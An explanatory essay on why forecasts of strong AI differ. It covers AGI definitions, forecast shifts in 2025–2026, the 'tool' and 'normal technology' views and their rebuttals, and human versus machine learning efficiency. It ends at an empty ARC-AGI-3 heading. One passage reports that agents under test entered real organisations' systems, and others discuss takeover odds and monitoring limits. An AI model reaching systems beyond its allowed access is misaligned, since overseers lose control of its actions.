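# Why Views on AI Timelines Differ, and Why Some Practitioners Do Not Expect Strong AI Soon

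## Strong AI, timelines, and the two meanings of optimism

An AI timeline is an estimate of when machines will be able to do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Forecasters call such a machine strong AI or, more often, artificial general intelligence (AGI). People who know the field well disagree about the date by decades. A few expect it in 2027, others in ten or twenty-five years, and AI researchers in surveys usually give dates near the middle of the century. Some of the engineers who build today's systems also say that strong AI does not worry them at all, which can mean that they think it is far away or that they expect it to turn out fine.

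### What counts as strong AI

The philosopher John Searle coined "strong AI" in his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* for a different idea, the thesis that a computer running the right program literally has a mind and understands things as a person does. To argue against it, he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for matching one string of Chinese characters to another. People outside pass in questions and get back answers as good as a native speaker's, but the man understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

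Forecasters don't need to take a side on that. They would count the room as strong AI if it answered well enough on enough subjects, whether or not anything in it understood the words, so a person can agree with Searle completely and still expect strong AI by 2030.

Even setting consciousness aside, speakers disagree widely about what counts as AGI. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the company suggested that AGI may have arrived with Astra or become imminent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came years earlier, and he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared it already here in 2023. He treats generality separately from level of skill: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of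 a text) were barely articulate but general. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who used the term "AGI" before companies took it up, would require a system that has read far less than a person and learns much better, and no current model comes near that. Ben Goertzel, another of those pioneers, has been using Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself. Astra is therefore AGI by Agüera y Arcas's standard but not by Bach's or Goertzel's, though all three could agree on every fact about what it does.

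One person's standard for AGI can also change over time. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He now thinks they cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, denies that the same models are intelligent at all, because he thinks a system shows intelligence only when it solves new problems without prior training.

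Forecasters mostly prefer to define milestones by the work AI can do, because someone can check this later. A forecast discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten defines AGI as the ability to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), forecasts "broadly superhuman AI", which The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports as AI at or above the level of the best human expert in almost every field. That is much harder than doing 90% of office jobs. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses two main milestones and calls neither of them AGI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, as roughly the point where an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. The later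 milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it corresponds to strong AI.

Other people use "timelines" to mean the time until different events. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several: the first system with a given capability, the first large effect on the physical world, and the moment after which human decisions no longer change the course of events. These events could be years apart.

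### A timeline is a spread of probability

Suppose a forecaster gives strong AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. The remaining 10% covers later dates and "never". Her median, the year by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not, is 2045.

At the end of 2026, this person can truthfully tell a journalist that strong AI is not coming soon, because she sees a 90% chance that it won't arrive by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance that it will take about nineteen years or more. She can also truthfully tell another journalist that there is a real chance of strong AI within two years, because 10% is a real chance for something this important. Someone who read both interviews would think they were with two people who held different views.

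It gets odder with a little arithmetic. Spread her probability evenly within each stretch of years:

- 2027–2028: 10 points over 2 years, or 5 points a year
- 2029–2045: 40 points over 17 years, or about 2.4 points a year
- 2046–2100: 40 points over 55 years, or about 0.7 points a year

The most likely single years (the mode of the distribution) are therefore 2027 and 2028, although her median is 2045. Her chance of strong AI within ten years is about 29%. If strong AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, she has to drop the first 10 percentage points and rescale the rest, which moves her median back seven years, to about 2052, even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

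In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, already had a median forecast of 2028 at the time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile of speed. The group later added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

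Many newspapers missed the difference. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, following The Guardian, reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind and now expected superintelligence in 2034. The forecasters objected, in a passage preserved on Longterm Wiki, that the press had compared their old mode with new medians. Some of the reported shift was real, however, and the 2034 estimate is now out of date.

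### The swings of 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025, predicted dates for AGI were getting earlier. OpenAI had just released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that follows AI closely, the heads of the big laboratories began to talk about AGI arriving within two to five years. By autumn, expectations had shifted back towards later dates. Companies had trained these models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and had hoped the skill would carry over to messier work like organising an event, but it mostly didn't. It also looked as if more than two-thirds of the improvement came from letting the models work longer on each problem, which is expensive and hard to repeat.

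On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected arrival of AGI moved back from July 2031 to November 2033 over about a year. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for top-expert-level AI from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November.

Expectations then shifted again. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer and AI researcher, called AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote about an earthquake in his profession. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, attributes the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which programmers could finally trust to work on a substantial project unsupervised. By July, Wiblin's own timeline had shortened by about a year, which he thought was typical of people who follow the subject.

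The AI Futures Project also shortened its timelines. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their dates as only slightly shorter.

In November, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher jumped from about 2030 to 2027. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Under even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's models, the chance of that much AI-driven acceleration by then was less than 4%.

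Wiblin points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks, rose at a fairly steady pace from September 2024 to mid-2026, through periods of both gloom and excitement about AI. Much of the movement in forecasts up to that summer reflected changes in how people explained the progress and how useful they found the products. The November revision is better justified, because METR had estimated the pace of progress itself. But it relies heavily on one company, and Zvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress down. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam rejects the forecasts of short timelines outright, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than those forecasts imply.

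### Dates in late 2026

Here is where some individuals and one team stood, with the event each of them was dating.

| Who | What the date is for | Date given | When stated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
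| Zvi | Superhuman AI Researcher | somewhat under 50% for 2027 | November 2026 | Zvi |
| Tao Lin, Anthropic | AI at or above the best human expert in almost every field | roughly the end of 2027 | 2026 | The Free Press Journal |
| Rob Wiblin, 80,000 Hours | full automation of AI research | plausible in 2028, with a real chance of the mid-2030s | July 2026 | Wiblin |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI that matches or surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2029 or 2030 | May 2026 | NDTV |
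| Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun | AI that could replicate a human worker | about ten years away | 2025 | 80,000 Hours |

The dates for LeCun and for Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, are second-hand. They come from an article by the policy researcher Helen Toner, who argued that even the sceptics had shortened their timelines from "decades away, if ever". Ten years is on the line between a short timeline and a long one. Some timelines are longer. 80,000 Hours also lists a podcast episode with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled *AGI is still 30 years away*, and Wiblin puts the longest timelines within the industry at about 25 years.

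### Soon or late, well or badly

In discussions of AI timelines, "optimistic" can mean expecting the technology to arrive quickly. When NDTV asked the AI engineer Srinivas Padmanabhuni about Hassabis's date for AGI, he said he was "not too optimistic" about it, meaning that he expected AGI later. 80,000 Hours likewise uses "radical pessimists" for people who believe that AI has stopped improving. Kokotajlo would count as an optimist in this sense because he expects AI to take over AI research in 2027, but hardly anyone would call him optimistic in the usual sense, since he describes himself as "scared, sad, and angry" about it.

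When strong AI comes and whether it goes well are separate questions, and prominent people hold all four combinations of answers.

Hassabis expects AGI soon and hopes it will one day help to cure all disease. He expects a change ten times as large as the industrial revolution, at ten times the speed. But Wiblin counts him among the laboratory leaders who want the world to be able to coordinate a pause if the evidence warrants one.

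Some people expect strong AI soon and fear it will go badly. Paul Christiano helped to invent the technique that made ChatGPT possible and later led safety work at the US government's AI agency. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he expects much faster progress within a year or two and puts the chance of an AI takeover near 50% if developers build as fast and as easily as they can. Kokotajlo and Lifland also belong in this group. Lin is harder to place, giving a very early date but putting the odds of takeover below one half and the chance that AI eventually removes humanity from the picture at about 20%.

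Some people expect strong AI relatively late but still worry that it will go badly. The philosopher Toby Ord has a timeline of around ten years, which is considered long among people who work on AI safety. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated a one in ten chance that badly controlled AI would destroy humanity's future within a century. That is far from expecting disaster, but it is still a serious risk. Marcus is closer to Ord than to LeCun on risk, since he signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause.

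LeCun expects strong AI to arrive late and turn out well. He thinks large language models are the wrong approach and is working on a different kind of system. He has also dismissed the fear that AI will take over the world.

The two answers do influence each other. Less time means less preparation, and Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe if it arrives in 2027. Fear can also delay strong AI. Lin wants companies to cut the pace of research by three quarters, and the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down by much. A forecaster who expects governments or companies to act on such warnings should give a later year, even if she agrees with Kokotajlo about everything the machines can do.

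## The argument that today's systems are engineering tools

Many engineers who say that strong AI doesn't worry them are thinking of the systems they build themselves. They know what each system is for and how much work it took to get it running, and they can't see how more of the same work would produce a machine that does nearly every intellectual job. Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

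1. Engineers build present systems to do tasks that people specify, such as transcribing speech.
2. The systems succeed because of the engineering that went into those tasks.
3. Successes of this kind don't add up to general intelligence, however many of them there are.
4. So nothing in present work shows a path to strong AI.

Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks come closest to making the whole argument that today's systems are engineering tools, though nobody has put it in exactly those words. Michael Jordan is the most useful source on the engineering, and Melanie Mitchell on why successes might not add up to strong AI.

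### What Ng, Brooks and Jordan claimed

In 2015, a journalist asked Ng about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking about AI. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. In the interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology". He called his field's work amazing but saw no realistic path from it to software that would "turn evil". He thought human-level AI would need algorithms quite unlike the ones he had. For example, machine translation programs had gone through nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it. Machine translation has improved a great deal since then, but it did so by using more text.

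Ng also compared preventing evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars, which may be a serious problem in hundreds of years but which nobody can usefully work on now. His "hundreds" or "thousands" of years referred to AI turning evil, and he added that he didn't know, so the comparison isn't quite a forecast that strong AI is centuries away. When the journalist asked him to look forty years ahead, he talked about what was missing and gave no date.

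Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, was firmer about timing in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), where he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data, had made real progress at sorting things into classes. A program could find what videos of cats have in common, but it didn't know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, couldn't explain its answers, and had no goals or wants. A malevolent AI would need an intention to harm people and a deep understanding of human motives, and Brooks didn't think faster chips would produce either.

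He compared the problem with flight. People had been building winged aircraft for over a century before researchers got one to land on a branch as a bird does. They succeeded mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling, though faster computers helped. He thought AI might, with spectacular luck, have the intentionality of a lizard in thirty years.

Part of Brooks's list is now out of date. A chatbot in 2026 can explain at length why a cat is closer to a dog than to a salamander, though whether it "knows" this in Brooks's sense is again Searle's question. Brooks's estimate of centuries is also less certain than it sounds. In the same essay, he cites an analysis of 95 past predictions of human-level AI, takes it to mean that everyone just guesses, and calls the time scale "a completely open question", which must also apply to his own estimate.

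Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, wrote about the engineering itself in his essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, published in spring 2018. Wright (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, shared it on the Computing Community Consortium's blog that May. Jordan begins with an ultrasound scan of his unborn child that showed white spots near the heart, which a geneticist took as a sign of a raised risk of Down syndrome. Jordan found that the research behind that rule had used a lower-resolution machine, so he suspected that the spots were only noise that the newer machine picked up. People had combined old data, a statistical rule and new equipment without an established discipline for doing so safely.

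He thought that most of what the public called AI was machine learning applied to problems like these, or to search and recommendations. He saw imitating human intelligence as a separate aim that was still very far off, and thought progress on one didn't have to mean progress on the other. This describes well what AI companies sold in 2018, but it was less useful as a guide to what came next, because OpenAI and its rivals later built their main products out of models that imitate human writing.

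### Whether successes add up

Mitchell (2021), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence, so that success at any one task counts as a step towards doing them all. People hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM described its question-answering system, Watson, in similar terms, and people said the same of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI.

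The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey got higher, but climbing trees doesn't lead to spaceflight. Hubert thought the obstacle AI researchers kept running into was common sense.

Mitchell's other fallacies help to explain why the mistake is tempting:

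- People assume that what is hard for them is hard for machines, so chess impresses them too much and walking down a crowded pavement too little.
- They give programs names that beg the question. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott advised a programmer who had called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed that it understood. A workshop report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), has a newer example. A program extracts information from texts, people say that it is "reading", and before long they believe that it does what human readers do.
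- They suppose that intelligence sits entirely in the brain, when some of it may depend on having a body.

Sceptics don't agree on all of this. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, rejects Moravec's paradox, the idea that tasks hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. He wrote an essay against it in January 2026, and *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, sums up his verdict as "neither true nor useful".

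Calling an inference a fallacy also shows only that its conclusion doesn't follow, not that it is false. The first-step fallacy therefore leaves open whether language models are a step toward strong AI. Among Mitchell's own examples, Deep Blue and Watson didn't lead to anything much more general, but GPT-3's successors are far more general than it was. Even Narayanan remarked that today's systems no longer focus on a single task, in a public discussion with Mitchell in spring 2025 that the two published as *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*. In answer to other questions, Mitchell listed what these systems still lacked, including a memory of their own experiences and an awareness of how reliable their own answers are.

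Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), gives a reason to expect that successes do add up. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he looked back over seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern several times. Researchers built their own knowledge of a task into a program, which helped for a while, and then a general method that could use more computing power overtook it. In chess, that method was massive search. In speech recognition, statistical programs overtook those that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later overtook the statistical programs. Go and computer vision followed much the same pattern.

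If Sutton is right, engineers partly misdescribe their own success. A speech recogniser works less because its makers understand speech than because they used a learning method that also works on images, translation and Go. Each success is then evidence about the same method, which seriously weakens the claim that successes don't add up. Sutton's argument doesn't show that the method will eventually cover everything people do, or when. A method for making many narrow systems isn't yet a general system either, although large language models have gone some way towards being one.

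### Three claims inside "tool"

In a video that The Robot Report quoted, Brooks said that AI systems had no intentionality and were "all very narrow tools". People who call AI a tool usually mean some combination of three things: it is narrow, it acts only when someone uses it, and it stays under its user's control.

Brooks thought in 2014 that the Roomba, iRobot's vacuum cleaner, might have more volition than any other robot in the world, even though its abilities were extremely narrow. It set off on a schedule, found its way around rearranged furniture and circled a dirty patch until the patch was clean. But it couldn't tell a person from any other obstacle and had no concept of a house.

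Here is how the three claims fare with three other systems:

| Claim | Chess program | Speech recogniser, 2015 | Coding agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is narrow | True | True | False |
| It acts only when someone uses it | True | True | True only of the start |
| It stays under its user's control | True | True | Usually true, but not reliably |

A chess program computes a move when given a position. Its user may not understand why the move is good and may lose to the program every time, but it can only propose moves. A speech recogniser turns sound into text. Even on a phone that listens all day for its owner's command, the recogniser only produces text, and a person or another program determines how that text is used.

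A coding agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads a project's files, writes a change, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours, without needing approval for each step. The model can also draft a contract or work on a mathematical proof, so it isn't narrow, though its results on real work are uneven. Someone has to start the agent, but it then chooses its own actions, whereas a chess program chooses only moves in a game.

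The user normally keeps control as well, by limiting what the agent can reach and stopping it. But in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents being tested had entered the systems of real organisations. Unlike a chess program, which stays under control by its nature, an agent needs controls that people have to build and keep checking.

The claim that systems are narrow matters most for timelines. The 2015 argument was based on systems that each did one thing, which doesn't describe the leading systems of 2026. This removes the simplest reason to expect a long wait, although a broad system can still be far from doing nearly all intellectual work. The other two claims matter mainly for risk, because an agent can act by itself and escape its user's control without being close to strong AI.

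### Building a powerful AI as a tool

"Tool AI" also has an older meaning, unrelated to timelines. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought its researchers had overlooked an obvious design. Google Maps calculates the best route and shows it to the driver, but it doesn't steer the car. A very advanced AI could work the same way, calculating which action would best serve some purpose and explaining the result to a person, who decides whether to act on it.

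Ng and Brooks called AI a tool because it was limited. Karnofsky proposed building AI without the part that acts, and the resulting tool could be far more capable than any person. Someone could like his proposal and still expect strong AI next year.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools tend to become agents, for two reasons. First, their owners have an incentive to stop requiring a person to approve every action, because waiting for approval makes a system slower and more expensive. Second, a system that can choose actions is better even at answering questions, because it can also choose which data to learn from, when to look something up and how long to work on a problem.

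The development of coding assistants has so far fit Gwern's argument. Early assistants suggested the next few lines of code, which the programmer accepted or rejected. The companies that sold them now sell agents that take over the whole task. Someone could still build a system to Karnofsky's design, but it would have to compete with these agents.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor set out the strongest recent version of the tool view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI a tool that people can and should keep under control, even though they accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything.

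They separate three steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Application (which they call innovation) turns a method into a product. Adoption happens when people and organisations change how they work to use the product. In an example from a reviewer for the law journal Jotwell, training the next language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is application, and persuading law firms to use that tool is adoption.

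The steps take different amounts of time. Invention can be fast, especially where a program can practise safely. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, as better software allowed more driving and more driving gave better data. But this took over two decades, because developers could not let the cars learn by crashing.

A tool can also fail in use in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the tool had been partly predicting what doctors already knew.

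Adoption is slower still. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, nearly forty years after Edison's first power station. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most of them used it rarely, and it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept Sutton's bitter lesson as a claim about methods but deny that it has ever been close to true of products. A social network's recommendation system uses general machine learning, but programmers may still have to write around a million lines of code to turn it into a usable product. They can therefore agree that methods are becoming more general and still expect the results to arrive slowly, one industry at a time.

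How well a new model performs therefore has little effect on their case. When OpenAI's GPT-5 fell short of expectations in 2025, some readers took this as support for it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned that such readers might not have understood the thesis.

That also limits what the thesis implies about the date of strong AI. Most of it concerns the delay between a capable system and its effects, and a machine could in principle meet the definition of strong AI years before most offices had changed. The thesis bears on timelines through a further claim, that AI can't learn to do most real work inside a laboratory. Much of the knowledge in an organisation isn't written down, so an AI would have to pick it up by working there, making mistakes no faster than customers and regulators tolerate. If that is right, slow adoption delays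 strong AI itself, though most of the delay disappears if a laboratory can train a system that learns a new job as quickly as a good employee does.

### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

In mid-2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answered this argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its first objection is that careful institutions don't set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis predictor, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for approval. It also cites Grok, the chatbot on Musk's social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" for hours after an untested update. Its owners took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

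The figure for doctors doesn't prove much, since it combines people who use a product constantly with people who tried it twice. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same complaint about the 40%. A better argument concerns who needs to adopt AI for *AI 2027* to come true. The group names AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies matter most. They have every skill needed to use their own models and face little regulation, so if AI speeds up AI research, the feedback loop can run inside a few firms even while the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly. METR's estimate that AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic fits this account better than one in which adoption is slow everywhere.

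The forecasters also deny that twenty years of work on self-driving cars reveals a speed limit. They argue that because a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, the slowness must come from how much data present systems need, which could fall. Their forecast doesn't depend on the sudden leap that Narayanan and Kapoor think unlikely. Their model shows continuous growth that becomes very steep, and they expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years.

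Weinberg, in *Is runaway AI coming in years or decades?*, reduces the dispute to two assumptions: that AI can greatly speed up its own development, and that it can then change the physical economy fast. An early date for strong AI depends only on the first, though the second matters for how soon people outside the industry would feel its effects.

### Where the two sides agree

In July 2025 Kapoor attended a workshop with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, which he, Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

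They define strong AGI as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Until such systems exist, both sides expect AI to be a normal technology and to "mostly function as a tool". Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would have failed or stopped being useful if someone built and deployed strong AGI within a decade.

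Both sides also thought AI might soon match experts on most existing tests yet still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. The *AI 2027* side expected such flaws to disappear within ten years, and plausibly within five. Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to last much longer, and think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.

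The two sides agree more about control than the word "tool" suggests. The joint essay recommends treating every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning it may not behave as people want, and not giving present systems autonomous control of critical infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapoor trust monitoring and restricted access, much as a company limits what its staff can open on its computers. *AI 2027* holds that this works for weaker systems but will fail as AI becomes superhuman.

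One of the agreements has already weakened. All the signatories expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project thought a very similar milestone might well come before 2028. Narayanan has changed his view much less. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he still expected the effects to take decades. But when he defended the framework at a large machine-learning conference that July, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said it holds unless there is some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself.

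## How much experience people and machines need in order to learn

A good employee learns a new job in weeks or months by getting some explanation and making a fair number of mistakes. AI companies usually give a model a new skill by training it on far more examples than any employee sees. Many researchers who expect strong AI to arrive late cite this gap as a main reason, though its size depends a lot on what they count.

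Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves for each example or hour of experience. Generalisation is how well something learned in one setting carries over to others. The two usually go together, because a learner who generalises well gets more out of each example. In a test of generalisation described by the University of Amsterdam (2025), children aged 7 to 9, adults and four leading AI models attempted analogy puzzles made of letters. The researchers then replaced the ordinary alphabet with Greek letters and with a row of arbitrary symbols, but kept the way the puzzles worked the same. The children easily beat the models, which did much worse once the symbols were unfamiliar.

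### Counting words

By the age of 13, a child has met at most about 100 million words, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. The latest estimate for AI comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), who thinks companies train frontier models on somewhere between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, and four tokens make roughly three English words. The ratio is therefore:

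- for 10 trillion tokens, 7.5 trillion words divided by 100 million, or 75,000 to 1
- for 100 trillion tokens, 75 trillion words divided by 100 million, or 750,000 to 1

*AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on Wellesley College's computer-science site, uses this sort of figure to argue that strong AI isn't close. The author calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day would hear only 105 million words by the age of four. No child hears nearly that many, yet four-year-olds talk and understand. The author concludes that a general intelligence would learn more like a child does.

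The comparison is a little unfair, though, because a frontier model can not only hold a conversation, as a four-year-old can, but also discuss contract law and write code in dozens of programming languages. The ratio doesn't show how much of the training text the model needed for conversation alone.

Since 2023, entrants in the BabyLM Challenge have trained small language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, and the organisers compare the models on grammar and other language tasks. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winning models in the first round beat some models trained on trillions of words. The largest models therefore train on much more text than is needed to learn grammar.

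However, a BabyLM entrant can show a model the same text many times, while a child mostly hears a sentence once. The organisers now cap total exposure as well as the size of the text, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which describes this year's edition, the fourth. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) found in September that the small models still fall short of people on tests of syntax, and it found no consistent pattern in whether transcripts of speech to children help. These findings fit the view in *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, that children's advantage comes from how they learn and not from how much they hear, although that view is a theoretical framework and not an experimental result.

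### Counting bytes

Yann LeCun argues that a small child has already had as much data as the largest language model, if everything the child sees is counted. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, that comes to about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes, nearly all of it about the physical world. All the text on the internet is also about 10^14 bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, and a person would need 400,000 years to read it.

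The word count shows that people need very little text, but the byte count shows that they learn from a lot of data overall. LeCun uses the byte count to argue that text alone can't teach a machine how the world works. But a byte of vision teaches less than a byte of text. For example, a child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes and learns almost nothing. Patel counts sensory input in tokens and estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of them by adulthood, still far fewer than the models get.

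He also objects, more convincingly, that blind people are as intelligent as anyone else. LeCun's 10^14 bytes all come in through the eyes, so a child born blind receives none of them, yet still learns to reason and talk. People's efficiency at learning therefore can't depend on that data.

Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University fed a model 61 hours of video from a camera on one baby's head, with the speech the baby heard, and it learned to match some words to objects. Lake told Scientific American that today's models don't need as much input as they get. In 2026, researchers from Meta, Stanford and elsewhere used about a thousand hours of such video in a harder test called EgoBabyVLM. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reported in *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* that leading models did worse than expected. However, a thousand hours is only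 a sixteenth of the childhood LeCun describes, and a model given only recordings can't pick up a ball to see what happens. The result counts against the models, but it doesn't show how they would do with a full childhood of video.

### From Atari to ARC

Video games allow a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can give a person and a program the same game and count how long each one plays. The classic example comes from *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman. They used Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's program DQN trained on the game for about 924 hours but scored less than a tenth as well as a professional games tester who had practiced for two. Later versions could eventually match or beat the tester's score, but after five hours of play they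 were hardly better than chance. Lake and his colleagues thought people learn faster because they build a model of what causes what, starting from an intuitive grasp of objects and of other people's goals.

The Atari result is now out of date. In 2021 the program EfficientZero beat the average human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, though it did much better on some games than on others. It learned to predict how a game would respond and used those predictions to plan, so it needed more computing but less experience. Tenenbaum still makes the broader argument. He told an audience at MIT that it was odd that AI could beat human biologists at protein folding without knowing what a protein is.

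People also start a new game with an advantage over machines, because they can use everyday knowledge. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues at Berkeley redesigned a game so that this knowledge no longer helped. Slashdot's *Why Humans Learn Faster Than AI* reported that people then struggled, while the machine learned at the same slow pace as before. A fair test therefore has to account for what each player already knows.

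In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account built-in knowledge, past experience and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough data. If two players reach the same level, the more intelligent is the one who needed less practice and less built-in knowledge.

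Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure this. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects and counting. Models scored very badly for years but have now nearly solved both versions. Some of this improvement may come from training aimed at the puzzles, since *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that even carefully designed sets of fixed puzzles become easier to overfit as companies gather training data for them.

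### ARC-AGI-3

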